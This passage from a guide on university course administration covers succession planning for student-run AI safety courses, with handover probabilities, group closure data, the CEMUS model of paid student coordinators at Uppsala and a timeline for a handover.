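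The successor also takes on a lot of work. An organiser in Christchurch, New Zealand, estimated that an eight-week course with around nine people attending each week took about 150 hours to run. That is nearly 19 hours per week of teaching, and more than the 135 hours a Berkeley student must put into a three-unit course. In a 2020 survey of effective altruism groups by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports student groups, the median group's organisers together spent 20 hours a month on their group. At that rate, they would need more than seven months to do the work for the Christchurch course. The Christchurch organiser had to make the slides, so a successor who inherits them should need less time.

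### How the risk adds up

If a course's organisers find successors each year with probability *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the course survives *n* handovers with probability *p*ⁿ. Even when *p* is 0.8, the course has only about a one-in-three chance of surviving five handovers. The probabilities here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Arrangement | Chance of continuing each year | Chance of surviving five handovers |
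|---|---|---|
| One candidate, who takes over with probability 0.6 | 0.60 | 8% |
| A successor found with probability 0.8 | 0.80 | 33% |
| Two independent candidates at 0.6 each | 0.84 | 42% |
| The same two candidates, plus a sponsor who stays with probability 0.95 | 0.80 | 32% |
| A professor who owns the course and stays with probability 0.95 | 0.95 | 77% |

A second candidate helps a great deal, because the course then fails only if both say no. If they decide independently, the probability of that is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. But two candidates' decisions are seldom independent. They may be friends who graduate together, or may both want the same research fellowship. Suppose that in one year out of five something makes both unavailable, and that in the other years each is independently available with probability 0.75. Each is still available 60 per cent of the time, but the chance of having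 at least one falls from 84 to 75 per cent, and the chance of the course surviving five handovers falls from 42 to 24 per cent.

Each year also affects the next. An organiser who starts late will probably recruit a small class, which leaves fewer possible successors for the following year. But a course can become more likely to continue as it gets older, because its materials improve and more students hear about it.

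The professor's 77 per cent is too high if it only allows for the risk of leaving, because a professor who stays may have to teach something else. If that happens one year in ten, the figure drops to about 46 per cent. However, a missed year does less harm to a professor's course than to a student course, which may lose the only people who knew how to run it. Students can also keep running their own course alongside the professor's. With the table's figures for two independent candidates and a professor, the chance that at least one of the two courses survives all five years is about 87 per cent.

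### How often student groups close

Nobody seems to have published how many AI safety groups or courses close each year. The closest figures are for effective altruism groups, which many AI safety groups grew out of, and most of those figures are several years old.

Moss's *Local EA group organizers survey 2019* covers 176 groups, 66 of them student groups. Asked whether their group would continue after its current leaders left, 58 per cent of organisers thought it more likely than not, and about 12 per cent thought the group was almost certain to end. The median answer from university groups was a 61–70 per cent chance of continuing. A group with a 65 per cent chance at each handover would have about a 12 per cent chance of surviving five handovers. But organisers were guessing about successors they might not have met yet, and Moss had no data on how many groups actually closed.

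The few figures on actual closures are much lower. CEA's *Growth and engagement in EA groups* (2023) reports on a December 2022 census of 337 groups. Twenty-eight said they were inactive, but half of those were new groups that hadn't started yet, so only 14 had stopped, or about 4 per cent of those that had ever been active. The true number must be higher, because a group that has closed rarely has anyone left to fill in a census. CEA's growth figures for 2022 give a sense of how much leaving out closed groups can distort the results. The number of groups grew by 43 per cent when CEA counted only those that still existed, but it estimated 31 per cent from the totals known at the time.

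When a reader asked whether the 2020 survey accounted for groups that had disbanded, the survey team replied that its chart didn't, but that comparing data from different years showed little sign of yearly attrition. The organisers in 2019 may therefore have been too pessimistic, or groups may often shrink without closing. Antonio writes in *What university groups may be doing wrong in leadership succession* that many groups grow and then lose traction, and that changes of leadership seem to be an important reason. In a review of its work in 2024, CEA called incomplete handover a common problem for university groups. A group that holds one social event a term still counts as active in a census even if its course ended long ago, so survival rates are probably higher for groups than for courses.

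AI safety groups have had less time to fail. *AI safety university organizing*, which summarises opinions from organisers at 13 groups, puts the worldwide total at about 70, up from almost none a few years earlier. It says with confidence that succession is a significant challenge. Many of these groups had changed leadership only once or twice by then, so even if every handover had succeeded, that would have been little evidence that the next five would.

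A campus that loses its AI safety group may wait a long time for another. In July 2026 the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to start groups, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. It attributes the shortage to how few students will start one with little initial guidance. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, a 2025 advice post for organisers, argues that finding a successor is much easier than restarting a group that has shut down.

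### Why it is hard to find a successor

The current class is the obvious place to find new organisers. Yixiong and Parv estimate that more than 90 per cent of the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative's organisers and engaged members had taken its fellowship. However, fewer than 20 per cent of fellows become engaged members. At that rate, a class of 30 would produce five at most, and some of those would be about to graduate or would not want to teach. The Initiative invites promising graduates of the fellowship to become organisers, and it was still running the programme in 2025–26.

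A popular course can still produce very few teachers. Lucy and Josh report in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that they accepted 32 people onto their first technical introduction at the University of British Columbia, but only one wanted to lead a group the following term. They eventually found successors. When Lucy spent the second semester on a fellowship in London, the course continued because other team members each took charge of one programme. Running for a term without a founder is useful practice for when the founders graduate.

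Groups can also recruit the wrong mix of people. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, a former leader of Oxford's group describes looking for technical students interested in research. The students they found thought research was cooler than organising, and weren't very good at organising. The leader had taken the job mainly because nobody else seemed willing to. The next handover went very well, which the leader attributes to luck. A group that chooses its members for research talent should also admit a few people who like organising.

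Organisers often choose a successor without asking whether that person wants to lead. guneyulasturker, who founded two student groups, did this with the first, a vegan society. The intended successor was responsible and hardworking but didn't want to lead. guneyulasturker didn't tell her the plan for fear of scaring her away, tried repeatedly to motivate her and stopped looking for anyone else. She left, and a friend of a friend who hadn't been involved in the group eventually took over. The second group's handover went far more smoothly, partly because guneyulasturker was open about it from the start.

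Antonio interviewed organisers and mentors for CEA over two months and found similar mistakes. Some organisers assumed that a keen member would take over naturally. Others chose a good successor but trained them too quickly, so the new leader couldn't find documents or didn't know whom to contact in the university. Antonio also warns about local obstacles, such as a campus where many third-year students spend the spring abroad, when they would be learning the job. Antonio reports only moderate confidence in these informal impressions.

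Good candidates also have reasons to refuse. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* advises students who already do valuable research not to give it up for more organising. That may be good advice for the student, but the course loses the people who know the subject best. Payment can help, and Yixiong and Parv consider a stipend for discussion leaders a worthwhile investment.

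### A Swedish centre that employs its students

Uppsala University's Centre for Environment and Development Studies (CEMUS) has paid students to run official courses for almost 30 years. It teaches sustainability, so it isn't evidence about demand for AI alignment, but it is a rare example of a university planning its course staffing around student turnover.

According to CEMUS, two Uppsala students in the late 1980s were disappointed that no course dealt with environment and development across disciplines. After a 1989 lecture by the American biologist Paul Ehrlich, they wrote a proposal for one, and several professors supported it. The vice-chancellor was impressed and, to the students' surprise, gave them the job of running it. The course, Humanity and Nature, began in autumn 1992. The students finished its description too late for the printed catalogue and had to advertise with a flyer.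 *The forest knows where you are* (Stoddard, 2017) describes more than 200 students at the first meeting. CEMUS says there were over 400, which may include applicants who didn't get a place.

In December 1996 the vice-chancellors of Uppsala and the neighbouring Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences signed an agreement to create a joint centre, which opened on 1 January 1997. CEMUS's *Student-Led Education for a Better World* explains how it divides the work:

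| Role | Who fills it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Course coordinators | Students employed by the centre, usually in pairs | Plan the course, choose readings, invite lecturers and lead seminars |
| Course work group | Researchers, teachers and often practitioners | Comment on the plan, suggest lecturers and take responsibility for examination |
| Management team | The director of studies and educational coordinators | Support the student coordinators and oversee the centre's long-term development |

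Coordinators tend to work on a course they have taken, and the centre often pairs people from different academic backgrounds. Everyone on the management team has experience of student-led education at CEMUS. A student can therefore take a course, then run it, then join the staff who help the next coordinators. When a coordinator graduates, the centre has to find a replacement, whereas in an ordinary student group the person leaving would have to do it. The academics who examine the course and the staff who know the procedures remain.

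CEMUS has advertised a couple of posts for teaching or course assistants. It is unconfirmed when in the year it usually recruits, how long the contracts last, how much they pay and how many students it employs.

CEMUS still teaches, and its list for 2026 has 11 separate courses over two semesters, two full-semester packages and three courses in a master's programme. It cancelled two courses that year. The agricultural university left the partnership in October 2023, and CEMUS gives no reason. Humanity and Nature, the course the centre was built on, had disappeared by 2017, according to Stoddard, who was then the centre's deputy director.

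CEMUS has also outlasted CEMUS Roots, its student organisation and council. CEMUS has been looking for students to restart Roots while preparing to celebrate its 35th year in 2027. The paid jobs continued when the voluntary organisation lapsed, which is good evidence for paying people, although CEMUS doesn't explain why Roots stopped.

An alignment group can ask for a smaller version of this that doesn't need a centre. A department could advertise two paid coordinator posts every spring, open to anyone who has taken the course, and have a professor set and mark the assessed work. The important step is for the department to advertise the posts itself. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, two students working eight hours a week for 14 weeks would cost $4,480. Harvard's course already draws some of its teaching fellows from former students, and two people who took the Turing Seminar in France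 were due to teach it the next year.

### A handover that starts 15 months early

Antonio recommends that leaders plan their succession 12 to 18 months before they leave, and that by their last term they only advise. The calendar below applies this advice to an organiser who graduates from an American university in May 2029. It assumes a student-taught course that carries credit, runs every semester and, as at Berkeley, needs new approval each time.

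| Date | Step | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| February 2028 | The organiser talks individually to the most engaged people in the current class | Everyone suitable also graduates in May 2029 |
| April 2028 | Two people agree to take over | The organiser has dropped hints but hasn't asked |
| May 2028 | The organiser moves the materials into a departmental account | Only one student can open the folder |
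| September 2028 | All three meet the sponsor and begin teaching together | By October, the sponsor still writes only to the organiser |
| Early November 2028 | The successors complete the forms for spring | The organiser does it because it is quicker |
| January 2029 | The successors run the course, and the organiser advises | The organiser steps in whenever something goes wrong |
| Early April 2029 | The successors renew the course for autumn and ask two people from their own class to follow them | Nobody in the class wants to help |
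| May 2029 | The organiser graduates and gives up access to the accounts | A mailing list or a bill is still in the organiser's name |

The two successors should graduate in different years, for example 2030 and 2031, so that there is always an organiser who has done the job before. If both graduate in 2030, the course will be at the same risk again a year later, because nobody experienced will be left to train the next pair.

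The organiser should describe the job honestly when asking, including the hours. Someone who agrees to "help out a bit" and then discovers a 150-hour course may leave halfway through. An unsure candidate can lead two sessions before deciding. If both say no, the organiser still has the summer and the start of the autumn term to find someone else, including doctoral students and people who have never taken the course.

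In the joint term, the successors should lead at least half of the sessions alone, with the organiser in the room but mostly silent. guneyulasturker found this difficult. Other members treated a founder's suggestions as decisions, and the founder always rescued events that were going wrong, so nobody else learned to. The successors also need room to change things. The Oxford leader reused the previous year's plan without much thought and later believed that their own plan would have been more motivating. In a credited course, the successors can replace readings and exercises freely, but they should check with the sponsor before changing the workload or the assessment.

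Course materials belong in an account that the department controls, since universities often close students' accounts after they graduate. *organize HANDOVERS*, oikos International's guide for its network of student groups, tells new leaders to get access to their chapter's official email addresses. Each chapter has at least two, one for general enquiries and one for whoever is president. Kairos, an organisation that supports AI safety groups, asks applicants who give a university email address to add one they are likely to keep after graduating. That helps Kairos stay in touch with them, but it doesn't help a new organiser find an old message from the registrar.

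The folder should contain the syllabus, session plans, slides, marking schemes and notes on what failed. It also needs the administrative records that are easy to forget, such as the last approved form, the sponsor's comments on it, the room-booking contact, the budget and a list of every deadline. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* recommends that every leader write a transition document. Its warning signs include information that only one person holds and students who want to help but can't find out how to apply. Organisers can find out what is missing from the folder by asking a successor to prepare next week's session and next term's form from it alone, and noting what they have to ask about.

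The sponsor should meet the successors while the organiser is still teaching, so that the organiser can vouch for them and the sponsor can watch them lead a session. A cautious professor may well refuse to sign a form that arrives by email in May from two students they have never met. The meeting is also a good time to ask whether the sponsor expects to be on leave in the next two years.

If nobody has agreed to take over by December 2028, the organiser should tell the sponsor that the spring course may be the last. The sponsor may know a doctoral student who wants teaching experience, or may be ready to make it one of their own courses. If neither works out, the organiser can close the course and leave the folder with the department. A student who wants to restart it in 2031 would then have a tested syllabus and an approved form to copy, much more than the Christchurch organiser had.

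### When the professor goes

Official courses have handovers too, though less often. American professors commonly take a sabbatical every seventh year, so any five-year period has about a 71 per cent chance of including one. The department can skip the course for a year without harm if the professor comes back to it. But the course may not resume if a colleague's new course takes its place on the timetable or the professor returns with a different research interest.

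A professor's departure is more serious, because someone else then has to take over the course. Princeton happened to have a second professor who wanted to teach the subject. At other universities, the department chair can prepare a replacement by having a colleague give a few of the lectures each year.

Grants end on known dates, but a funder can also withdraw from a whole area. Open Philanthropy closed its funding programme for university groups and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos. Those groups could apply elsewhere, but a single course that relies on a foundation to fund its teaching assistants might not have that option. Before the last funded term, the professor should work out how the course would run without the grant. Computing for final projects is usually the easiest cost to cut, because students can replicate a small experiment for much less than original research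 costs. Paid assistants are much harder to do without, so a department that wants to keep the course should start budgeting for them a year before the money runs out.

Student organisers can still help after the course becomes official. A reading group that still meets every term can tell the chair how many people are waiting for the course and supply experienced assistants to a professor teaching it for the first time. If no professor is free to cover a sabbatical, the group can ask whether a doctoral student who meets the university's teaching rules could teach the course that year.
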